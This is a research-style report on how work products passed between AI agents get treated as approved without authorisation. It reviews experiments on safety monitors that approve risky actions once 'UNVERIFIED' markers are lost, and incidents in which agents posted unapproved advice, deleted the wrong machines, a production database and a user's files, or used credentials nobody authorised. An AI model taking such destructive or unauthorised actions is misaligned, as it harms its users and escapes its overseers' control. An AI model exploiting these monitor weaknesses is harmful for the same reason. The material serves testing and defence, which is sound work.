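# Preventing unapproved changes in the category of work products passed between AI agents

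## What it means for a work product to change category

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: a model that reasons, tools (outside functions or programming interfaces) that the agent uses to act, and instructions that set its task and limits. A coding agent, for instance, can read a company's code, edit files and run commands.

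A multi-agent pipeline divides a job among several agents. One might analyse a problem, another plan the work, a third write the code and a fourth deploy it. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this arrangement is attractive because each agent has less text to process and developers can specialise, audit or replace each one separately. However, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with a single agent and adding others only where they need different instructions, tools or policy, because splitting a job too early creates more prompts, logs and approval points.

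A work product is anything that one agent produces and another uses, such as a note, a plan, a code change, or a report. In a handoff, one agent passes a work product or a task to the next, usually as text. OpenAI uses "handoff" only for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and uses "agents as tools" for cases where a manager agent calls on specialists and keeps control of the reply. Both count as handoffs in this report because text passes between agents in each case.

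How much information one agent passes to the next depends on the system's design. According to *Handoffs*, the receiving agent in OpenAI's agent software kit gets the entire conversation history unless the developer filters it, and the sending model can attach a few structured details, such as a reason or a priority. Other pipelines pass along only a summary or a plan, so the next agent works without the context behind it. A user's wishes may then go through several model-written texts before an agent acts on them, and a condition can disappear or change in any of those texts.

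### Category as permission

A work product's category is what others accept it as, which determines what they may do with it. They may read and correct a draft, or build on a plan. A commit is a change recorded in the shared code, where a release process may pick it up. A deployment is a change running in the live system, where customers and other programs depend on it.

The file format and wording of a work product do not determine its category. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, point out that two files in the same data format can have different roles, one as a table of claims and the other as an implementation plan. Many coding tools have a "plan mode", in which the agent explores the code and proposes changes before making any. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, observe that the resulting plan is a proposal for the developer to question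 and revise, and also a detailed instruction for the agent that will carry it out. The proposal and the instruction can have exactly the same wording. The difference is the developer's authorisation, which is part of the plan's history and cannot be established by reading the plan.

A pipeline needs a label, a machine-readable record of a work product's category (or of how far to trust its content) kept separate from the text. Many pipelines have no label and rely instead on a phrase in the text, such as "draft only", which any rewrite could remove or change.

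Systems that do keep such records tend to order the categories. *XFlow* (2026) describes a programming system for multi-agent workflows in which values pass from unknown to proposed, validated and committed, a sequence it interprets as increasing authority. A proposed value has merely arrived from a known producer, a validated one has passed structural checks, and later stages may rely only on a committed one. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) orders its states as draft, validated, approved and released, followed by two retirement states, and requires an explicit governance decision for every transition. It also rules out any change of state by association, so a draft does not become approved just because something approved depends on it.

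A promotion is a move to a category that permits more consequential use. The term comes from software delivery. In Google Cloud's *Promote your release and manage approvals*, promoting a release means sending the same release to the next target in a delivery sequence. The operator can require approval for any target, and the release then cannot reach that target until someone with an approver role approves it. This approval requirement is a gate, meaning a check outside the agents that must pass before a promotion or an external action takes place. Silent reclassification is a change in how others treat a work product without approval from any authorised person or rule.

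Finishing a task does not by itself change the category of the work product, though the two are easy to confuse. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agent tasks defines states such as working, failed and completed, where "completed" means that the task finished successfully. If an agent's task was to write a draft, the work product is still a draft when the task is completed.

### The running example: a column in a customer table

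Suppose a company keeps customer records in a database table with a column, `legacy_rate`, that appears to be unused. The database owner, who is responsible for the table, asks a pipeline of four agents for a plan to remove the column. The owner wants only a plan and intends to read it before deciding anything.

An analyst agent searches the main application's code, finds no reference to the column and drafts a procedure for removing it. It adds a note: "Draft. Nobody has confirmed that billing does not read this column." A planner agent turns the draft into numbered steps and leaves out the note because it is not a step. A coding agent receives the steps, writes the migration (a script that changes the database's structure) and commits it. A release agent finds the committed migration and runs it in production.

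| Agent | Action | Change of category | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Writes the draft and the billing note | None; it is a draft | No approval needed |
| Planner | Rewrites the draft as steps, omits the note | Draft to plan | Nobody |
| Coding | Writes and commits the script | Plan to commit | Nobody |
| Release | Runs the script in production | Commit to deployment | Nobody |

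The planner's row is the debatable one, since the owner did ask for a plan. But "plan" can mean either a document that proposes steps or a course of action that someone has accepted, and the owner asked for the document. The category changed when the planner's output went to the coding agent as steps to carry out while the billing question was still open. That question was a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it.

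Dropping even one database column carries risk. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, the software company's guide for its own engineers, classifies this as a destructive operation that is hard to roll back, and warns that running processes may still rely on the column. A reverse script can restore the column but not the values it held. GitLab therefore spreads the change over three releases. The first makes the application ignore the column, the second drops it, and the third removes the ignore rule.

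Considered individually, the later agents' actions are defensible. The coding agent coded the steps it received, and the release agent released a committed script it found. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a system-level failure, in which every agent can look compliant while a constraint stops governing the action that matters.

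### How a category changes without approval

The planner lost the sentence that served as a label. Silent reclassification can also happen when an agent assigns a label it has no authority to give, or when the receiving agent ignores a label that arrived intact.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies pipelines in which a planner claims that an action is authorised and the claim is tagged "UNVERIFIED". When a summariser or memory component shortens the text, it can drop the tag but keep the claim, leaving the safety monitor, a model that approves or refuses actions, with only "this action is authorized". Ordinary shortening is enough to cause this, though an attacker could also remove the tag on purpose. Hu chose actions that are legitimate only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an internal dashboard, so whether the monitor should approve them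 depends on the information in the tag. How often the tag disappears varies widely with the model doing the shortening. Some of the tag's meaning can also be lost when the caveat remains, as in a summary that read "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available", which no longer clearly ties the caveat to the claim.

A work product can get an unfounded label from a step that only resembles a check. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) give an example in which one agent claims that a task deserves priority, a second agent replies that the analysis is correct, and the system marks the claim "validated", although neither agent has looked at anything new. They distinguish tools that observe the world (a database query), tools that compute from observations (a sort) and tools that generate propositions (another language model), and argue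 that the output of a generating tool should never count as an observation. In the column example, the planner might ask a reviewer model about the draft and then write "billing dependency: cleared". The reviewer would have added evidence if it had searched billing's code, but only an opinion if it had just read the draft.

Their argument that such circular support is inevitable applies, as they state, only to designs that treat all tool outputs alike. It also concerns whether a claim deserves belief, not whether anyone has authority to act on it. A sound finding that billing never reads the column would answer the analyst's question but would not entitle anyone to run the script.

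A label can also be present and have no effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that needs a security review before it leaves the company. A reviewer agent reports that approval is missing. The handoff still mentions this but describes approval as a formality to complete afterwards, and the executing agent acknowledges the gap and requests the send. The paper distinguishes "semantic availability", where the information can still be read, from "operational preservation", where it still restricts what happens next. The executing agent had been instructed to treat caveats as non-blocking, so the experiment is better evidence of the rewording's effect than of carelessness by the executor. In the column example, the same failure would occur if the release agent wrote "billing confirmation outstanding, follow up after release"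 and ran the script. Passing on the full conversation history would have kept the analyst's note from being omitted, but would have done little to stop the release agent from treating the confirmation as a follow-up task.

The constraint has lost what Li and colleagues call "operational force." They define a constraint as having this force when it is available at the point of action, attached to the authority behind the action, checkable against the action's actual effect, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. A sentence in the context window meets only some of these conditions.

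The vendor case also shows the reverse of a promotion, in which a binding requirement becomes advice. Sun and colleagues represent a blocker by four elements: the instruction to stop, the unmet prerequisite, the authority who can resolve it, and a permitted fallback in the meantime. "Do not run this until the head of billing confirms; until then, leave the column in place" has all four. "Consider checking with billing" keeps only the topic. The downgrade can be deliberate. In one of the attacks Chen and colleagues simulated, a relay between agents rewrites a requirement as advice. Whether or not it is deliberate, the downgrade expands the set of permitted actions without anyone changing the script's label. A pipeline that checks only for drafts becoming commits will miss it, so requirements need labels as much as plans do.

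The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. Chen and colleagues make this point about accidental loss and deliberate tampering, noting that a structured format can carry a well-formed forgery and that a digital signature can protect a list of requirements that was already incomplete when the agent signed it. Neither remedy would stop a release agent that reads an accurate label and proceeds anyway, so that case needs a gate.

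### Errors, injected instructions and bad decisions

A work product can be silently reclassified without containing any factual error. Even if every line of the analyst's draft is true and billing never read the column, the deployment would still have gone ahead without approval, and the company would have been lucky that the draft was right. Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source may not catch the problem either, because the planner's steps can match the draft's procedure exactly.

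Prompt injection is closer to a change of category. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as a web page or the output of a tool. Chen and colleagues tested one in which a fake policy lookup told an agent that the requester had revised a requirement. Defences against injection look for added content, but in Hu's central case nobody has added anything, so a scanner checking the planner's numbered steps for hostile text would find none. An injected line can cause a change of category by forging an approval or persuading an agent to drop a blocker, but the same change can also happen without an attacker.

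An approved decision can also turn out badly. If the database owner reads the draft, including the billing note, and orders the removal anyway, a broken billing run results from a poor decision by someone entitled to make it. The boundary is less clear in practice. Of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed, six described skimming plans, capping the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. These still count as approvals, though weak ones. A harder case is an owner who approves the planner's version, which no longer contains the note. That approval is genuine for the text the owner saw, but it cannot count as a decision to accept the billing risk, because the owner never learned of it.

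### Why a pipeline still needs promotions

Freezing every work product in its first category would prevent silent reclassification, but it would also stop the pipeline from delivering anything. Chen and colleagues therefore count both the decisions that break a requirement and the decisions that go through and satisfy all of them, so that a system cannot look good merely by declining to act. Hu found a related drawback to keeping the "UNVERIFIED" tag in view, which made some monitors refuse harmless requests along with the risky ones.

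Blockers also have to be removable. Sun and colleagues argue that an established judgment should change when new evidence, new authorisation or corrected reasoning warrants it, and that a good test would reward responding to reasons over resisting change. The analyst's note should eventually be removed, but only after someone from billing has answered it.

In a legitimate run of the column example, the planner's steps go back to the owner with the note attached. Billing confirms that it does not read the column, and the owner accepts the plan. The coding agent writes the scripts for GitLab's three releases, and the owner approves the exact version of each. A gate compares each script the release agent submits with the version the owner approved, and lets it through to production only if they match.

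## Incidents in which drafts and proposals were acted on as if approved

Public information about these failures comes mostly from press reports, short company statements and posts by the people affected. Five incidents that came to light in 2026 are documented in enough detail to examine. In one, an agent at Meta published an analysis that nobody had approved. In another, US forces prepared to board a ship based on a report that a chatbot had helped write. In the other three, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted virtual machines, a database and personal files that its users had not asked it to delete.

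### Meta: an analysis posted as an answer

In March 2026 a Meta software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted a reply there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. A second employee followed the advice in the reply. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that this set off a chain of events that left sensitive company and user data open to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

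The agent posted an analysis meant for one engineer on the forum, where it became advice to anyone reading. The Information reports that the request was for an analysis, not a draft reply. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* adds that the agent's designers meant it to answer the engineer privately, and that it had no approval workflow for forum posts. The engineer never got the chance to read the text and decide whether to share it.

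The reply's status changed again when the second employee treated it as fit to carry out on live systems. Meta's defence rests on this step. A spokesperson, paraphrased in Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*, said that the agent did nothing technical beyond posting inaccurate guidance, and that changes made by people caused the exposure. Down (2026), in *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, emphasises the agent's role, saying that it instructed an engineer to take the harmful actions. Both descriptions fit the same sequence of events. Meta is right that a person changed the access settings, but a reply on an engineering forum has some standing because a colleague chose to post it, and no colleague had chosen to post this one.

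In The Decoder's account and Meta's statement, an employee's action after the post opened access to the data. This version is better supported than ComplexDiscovery's, in which the post itself opened access. It also points to a second missing check, on the change to the access settings. A human colleague could just as easily have given bad advice, and a review of the change might have caught it either way. Meta says that nobody mishandled user data and that it found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

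### The US military: a chatbot's conclusion in the format of an intelligence report

The second incident did not involve a pipeline of agents. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that a report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese vessel in the region was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

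Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account of how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached a conclusion about what the ship was carrying. To write up this conclusion, the analyst went back to AI, which put it into the usual format for intelligence reports. The format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

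The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and an inference that nobody had checked went out in a form that readers associate with checked analysis. The second failure would have remained even if the chatbot had been right. Romanchuk and Bondar's rule, that text from a generating tool should never count as an observation, would have applied to both uses of AI.

No one verified the report before it circulated. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and the intelligence agencies, where different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. The Pentagon has principles that require its AI systems to be traceable, but officials dug into the report only just before the planned operation, according to the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They then found that AI had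 helped to generate the report and that the chatbot was wrong. Their scrutiny worked, but it came at the point of effect, meaning the place where an action changes the outside world.

The evidence for this incident is limited. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false", and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). There is therefore no official account to compare with CNN's.

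### OpenAI: deletions beyond what the user asked for

Two weeks before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI described the relevant behaviour in the model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT168, retells two of the system card's examples.

In one incident, a user asked the model to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated on a cloud provider's hardware) named 1, 2 and 3. The model did not find those names where it looked and, without asking the user, deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. This ended running processes and forcibly removed working files. The model acknowledged only afterwards that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone. According to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), a Chinese report on the deletions, this happened in real use inside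 OpenAI, and the model stopped only when the user objected.

In the other example, the model could not read the cloud files for a project. It searched for credentials, found some in a hidden local cache and used them without the user's authorisation. Giving the model access only to the credentials its task needed would have prevented this.

The system card attributes this behaviour to the model being too eager to finish the task and reading instructions loosely, assuming that an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI said that destructive actions should be rare, but acknowledged that Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

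The user reports followed within about a week of the July release. Bruno Lemos, a developer, had asked for a small set of basic data to test an application on his own computer. 鹭羽 writes that the model did this properly, ran its end-to-end tests and then began clean-up operations that nobody had requested. These destroyed Lemos's production database. The model could not restore it automatically, but Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

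Deleting leftover test data is a normal last step in testing, but the agent wrongly deleted records that were not test data. To do this, it must have had a working connection to the production database, which a local test did not need. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was running the software in Full Access mode, which removes most limits on what the agent can access. The missing checks were separation between the test and production systems and required approval for any deletion in production.

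Matt Shumer, the founder of the AI company OthersideAI, lost almost all the files on his Mac. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident as a failed delegation. In its account, Shumer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory. Codex passed part of the job to a subagent, which issued a recursive delete, a command that removes a folder and everything in it. The command destroyed most of his home directory, the folder that holds his personal files.

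OpenAI's explanation is narrower. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, about "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. These occurred most often when users had enabled full access and ran Codex without automatic review or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, a setting that normally holds the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted `$HOME` itself, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake". The model probably meant to delete its temporary folder but ran the command while `$HOME` still pointed to the user's files.

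Sottiaux's statement doesn't mention a subagent, and it describes a wrong target more than a misunderstanding about authority. Xu and colleagues interpret the same statement as attributing the deletion to full file access that the user's request had never authorised. The two readings are compatible if access is distinguished from authority. Enabling full access makes the agent technically able to delete anything, but a request to clean one folder authorises deletions only in that folder. The sandbox and the automatic review were both off, so nothing outside the model restricted it to the deletions the user had authorised.

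The explanation fits Shumer's case better than Lemos's, since a production database is not normally stored in a developer's home directory. OpenAI's remedies also concern the conditions under which the agent runs. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company offered a mitigation step along with the probable cause, and it-daily reports that OpenAI was preparing security updates.

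### Causes, and the role of handoffs

The five incidents include examples of all three causes of silent reclassification: a lost label, a label assigned without authority, and an ignored label. Some incidents fit these causes more clearly than others.

| Incident | What was treated as what | How the category changed | Handoff between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum post | Analysis for one engineer, as published advice | Agent gave it a status without authority | No; one agent, then an employee |
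| Ship report | Chatbot's inference, as an intelligence report | Origin missing from what readers relied on | No; an analyst used AI twice |
| Virtual machines | Approval to delete 1, 2 and 3, as approval to delete 5, 6 and 7 | Agent disregarded a readable limit | None described |
| Lemos's database | Production records, as disposable test data | Agent gave them a status without authority | None described |
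| Shumer's files | Clean-up of one folder, as deletion of the home directory | Limit lost in delegation, or a plain error | Yes, according to Xu and colleagues |

The virtual machine incident is the clearest case of a disregarded limit. The user's request named the machines, and no summary had removed the names. A gate that compared each target with the approved list would have blocked machine 5 without analyzing the task.

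The ship report is harder to classify because Schuler doesn't describe a warning that the second use of AI removed, so the label may never have existed. The effect on the officials who received the report was the same, because they had a polished document and no prominent record of how the analyst had produced it. The incident can also be described as a case where the standard format gave the analysis a status it had not earned. The missing record calls for a record of origin that stays with the document, while the unearned status calls for a rule about who may issue a document in that format.

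Shumer's case is the only one of the five with a reported handoff between agents, and the cause of the deletion is disputed. If the main agent passed on the goal of cleaning up but not the restriction to one folder, a label was lost in the handoff. If the subagent knew the restriction and deleted the wrong folder because of a mix-up over `$HOME`, it was an execution error that a perfect handoff would not have prevented. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have contained the damage in either case.

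A single agent with more access than its task required is enough to explain the Meta case and the other two OpenAI cases. Improving the text that passes between agents would have done little in most of these incidents, but a check outside the agent, before the post or the deletion, could have stopped them.

### What incidents can and cannot establish

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that this failure can happen without an attacker. In these accounts, nobody planted instructions in the forum question, forged an approval or tampered with a message. People made ordinary requests, for an analysis, some test data or a tidier folder, and the tools went further than anyone had approved.

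These reports cannot establish how often such incidents happen. Sottiaux counted a handful of deletion reports but did not say how many Codex sessions there were. As 李 points out, a few users' accusations, even credible ones, do not reliably prove that the model alone was at fault, because many other variables can make an AI system misbehave. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.5 indicates the direction of change but does not provide a rate that a pipeline's owner could use for planning.

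Publicity also distorts the sample. A Mac's owner notices at once if its files are gone, and a founder with a large following can make the loss news within hours. When an unapproved draft reaches production and happens to work, nobody has a reason to investigate, so such silent reclassifications are probably the least likely to appear in press reports.

None of the five reproduces the chain of rewrites in the column example either. Evidence for that mechanism has to come from experiments in which researchers know what the user withheld and can read every handoff, as Xu and colleagues could in their benchmark of harmless office tasks.

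## Testing whether handoffs between agents preserve status

Unlike the incident reports, two experiments from 2026 make comparisons in which only the handoff changes. Hu kept an action and a claim of authorisation fixed, removed the words that marked the claim as unverified, and measured how much more often a safety monitor approved the action. Sun and colleagues started with blockers a reviewer had correctly identified and measured whether those blockers still blocked anything after a handoff. A team can adapt both designs to test its own pipeline.

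### Removing the "unverified" marking

For the September 2026 study, Hu wrote 40 risky actions that a monitor should approve only with verified authorisation, such as merging a code change with one approval instead of the required two. Another 16 actions were routine and safe, such as renewing the certificate of a test website. The monitor saw each action with a short note, which had four versions.

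| Condition | What the note says about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing |
| Marker visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Marker lost | "this action is authorized" |
| Explicitly verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

The main measure is the status-loss effect, which is the rise in approvals when the marking disappears:

status-loss effect = approval rate (marker lost) − approval rate (marker visible)

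Hu also calculated the effect of an unsupported claim (marker lost minus no claim) and the extra approval from verification (explicitly verified minus marker lost). The table shows approval rates for the 40 risky actions in per cent and the status-loss effect in percentage points.

| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified | Status-loss effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67 | 78 | 85 | 81 | 7 |
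| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 | under 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 50 | 88 | 94 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | 9 | 98 | 98 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 5 | 60 | 61 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30 | 65 | 88 | 86 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 6 | 99 | 100 | 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 52 |

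Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate rose from 5% to 60% when the marking was lost, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 9% to 98%. On all eleven monitors, the approval rate without the marking was within six points of the rate when the note contained "VERIFIED", so a bare statement of authorisation had nearly the same effect as a verified one.

A monitor can show a small status-loss effect and still be unsafe. Mistral-7B's effect was zero because it approved essentially every risky action once the note mentioned authorisation, with or without the marking. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when the note made no claim and 99% when the claim was explicitly unverified. Preserving the marking would not help with either monitor. Anyone repeating the test should therefore check the approval rate with the marking visible, as well as how much the rate changes when the marking is removed.

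The marker-lost note also drops the phrase "Planner-Agent asserts that", so these figures reflect the loss of both a warning and an attribution. Hu tried to separate the two effects on three monitors. With only the attribution "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% with "UNVERIFIED" (this run used a lower-precision copy of the model). Llama-3.1-8B approved only 19% with the attribution alone, so the attribution accounted for most of the effect on that monitor.

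Most of these monitors are small. The nine open-weight models have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, cheap model. The percentages are therefore poor predictors of how a current frontier model would respond. They do show that two monitors can respond in opposite ways to the same marking, which is a reason to test the model that a pipeline uses.

### How often ordinary handoffs lose the marking

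Hu next checked whether summarisers and memory components remove the marking without being asked. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, classified the outputs without knowing which model had written them. Of 60 summaries by five models, 10 to 13% lost the unverified status outright, and 17% lost or weakened it. Almost all the outright losses came from the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with five to seven in its 12 summaries, and three of the other four models had none.

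Memory components, which shorten notes for storage, performed much worse. Across 250 notes, outright loss ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had lost nothing in its 12 summaries, so good performance as a summarizer did not predict good performance as a memory component.

In the full pipeline, a proposer wrote the marked claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a separate monitor decided whether to approve the action. The chain raised the approval rate for risky actions to between 57% and 81%.

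| Monitor | Risky actions approved: marker intact | After the chain | Safe actions refused: marker intact | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the marker intact, Qwen2.5-14B approved no risky actions, but it also refused all 16 safe ones, so it was not distinguishing between them. If the test had included only risky actions, the model would have looked like the best monitor of the three.

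When Hu replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B with a better summariser, Llama-3.1-8B, the status wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%. But the two monitors in that comparison still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, down from 53% and 58%. Typical summaries kept the caveat but separated it from the claim.

### Blockers that remain visible but stop binding

An August 2026 study by Sun and colleagues examined requirements rather than claims, with 1,296 main runs across six model configurations. In each run, a reviewer with access to the full record correctly identified a blocker, another model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor saw the handoff but not the policy behind it. The source permissions never changed, so any action forbidden at the start was still forbidden at the end.

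Each blocker had the four fields described earlier: stop status, prerequisite, authority and fallback. The researchers put the handoff writer in conditions that encouraged five kinds of distortion.

In the table, a record counts as damaged if the handoff no longer requires the blocker to be resolved before the action is taken. The middle column shows how each distortion would look in the column example.

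| Transformation | What it might do to the billing question | Record damaged | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blocker passed on directly) | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several stages | Shortens the note to "remove unused column" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | Turns the check into a later step of the migration | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence (repeated low-risk framing) | Reports that everyone considers the change low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
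| Ownership deferral | Tells the next agent to check with billing if needed | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | Cites a similar column that the team removed last month | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the blocker, so these percentages do not estimate how often handoffs fail in normal use. The compression test also used a single model response to simulate the whole series of stages, so the 97.2% does not come from a real chain of agents.

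Comparing the last two columns is more informative because counting forbidden actions would rank both the handoff methods and the models differently from counting damaged records. Compression damaged more records than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. A version of compression that kept a fixed set of fields damaged 27.8% of the records without causing any forbidden action. Among the models, GPT-5.4-mini's runs had 22.7% damaged records and no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs in thinking mode had 64.8% damaged records and 58.3% forbidden actions.

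In a second set of runs, the researchers restored one field of the handoff at a time. Unrepaired handoffs led to forbidden actions in 81.2% of runs. Restoring only the prerequisite, so that the handoff again mentioned the missing approval, lowered the rate to 73.4%, while restoring only the stop status lowered it to zero. This is partly because the executor's instructions told it to treat explicit blockers, but not caveats, as binding. Even so, mentioning the missing approval without saying "stop" does little to restrain such an executor.

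### Why a harmless ending can hide a broken handoff

Sun and colleagues also took 64 mostly damaged handoffs and replayed each through two executors, for 128 runs per condition. In one condition, they restored all four fields. In another, they left the handoff unchanged and prompted the executor to check for visible authorisation.

| Change | Record still damaged | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
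|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Prompt to check authorisation | 95.3% | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The 0% for damaged records was guaranteed, because the researchers had just inserted the fields. The restoration also updated the handoff's status flags and recommended action, so the fall in forbidden actions is the effect of all these changes together, not of the four sentences alone.

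The prompt protects only one decision by one executor, even though its results in the last column are about as good as the repair's. If the release agent in the column example checks for approval and stops, the stored plan may still describe billing as a formality. Another agent that reads the plan a week later, without the same prompt, gets the damaged version.

An executor can also do no harm for reasons unrelated to the handoff. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. When the session outgrew the model's working memory, software replaced the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. This is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself. A neutral message such as "continue" followed. Their figures for 100 sessions give this breakdown:

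| Summary | Agent deleted email | Agent deleted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the instruction | 2 | 23 |
| Lost the instruction | 28 | 47 |

No session had a deletion before compaction. After compaction, 70 sessions ended harmlessly, but the instruction was already gone in 47 of them. A test that only counted deletions would have missed nearly two-thirds of the lost instructions.

Losing more information in later handoffs can make the final outcome look better. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) passed private facts and the rules about sharing them through three handoffs. Later handoffs sometimes dropped the fact along with the rule, so the final output leaked less even though the rules had survived no better. In the column example, a summary that lost both the billing note and the column's name would stop the deployment, and a test of outcomes would record a success.

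### Why added caveats and suspicious monitors work unevenly

Hu took the 15 risky items per monitor that had lost their status in the full pipeline and added a tag to the end of each note saying the claim was unverified. Approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but remained between 41% and 69%, compared with 0 to 8% when the original marking was visible. Placing the tag next to the claim seemed to work better, although only four notes per monitor still contained a claim to tag.

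Moving the status into a structured field did not reliably protect it from a summariser. Hu passed the same status through two summarisers, both as prose and as a JSON field. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it every time as prose but only 10% of the time as a field. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it 20 to 25% of the time as prose and 85 to 88% as a field. A field protects the status reliably only if software passes it on directly, so that no model has to copy it.

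The alternative is to leave the handoff as it is and make the monitor stricter. Hu instructed monitors to treat an action as authorised only if somebody had explicitly verified the authorisation. The instruction eliminated the status-loss effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe actions even though the note described their authorisation as verified.

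These results seem to conflict with the 1.6% that Sun and colleagues achieved with a prompt, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Every task in the Sun study contained an unresolved blocker, so an executor that always asked for approval would have scored perfectly. Hu's safe controls exposed that kind of blanket refusal. In the inbox experiment, the user repeated the instruction after compaction, and sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100.

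### A planted-marker test for one's own pipeline

A planted-marker test puts work products with a known status into a pipeline and checks what happens to that status at every hop. The team first writes scenarios that resemble its real work and gives each one several versions. For the column example, they could be these:

| Version | Planted status | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Marked item | Nobody has confirmed that billing does not read the column | Stop and ask billing |
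| Safe control | Billing has confirmed, and the owner has approved this script | Run the approved script |
| No status | The draft mentions neither billing nor approval | Ask for approval |

The safe control needs a genuine approval in the test system, so that running the script is correct. The version without a status shows what the agents do by default. If they always ask for approval even without a status, a good result on the marked item is only weak evidence that the marking had an effect.

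The planted markers should include many limits on what the agent should leave alone, because summaries often drop them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 constraints that users set in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of them overall. They lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 37% of the limits on what to leave alone and 36% of the instructions on how to work. The limits should also vary in how firmly they are worded, because the receiving agent may not follow a vague one even if it arrives intact. In the tests by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini disclosed a private fact in 35 of 48 outputs when the note used the phrase "use discretion", and in two of 48 when it called the fact confidential.

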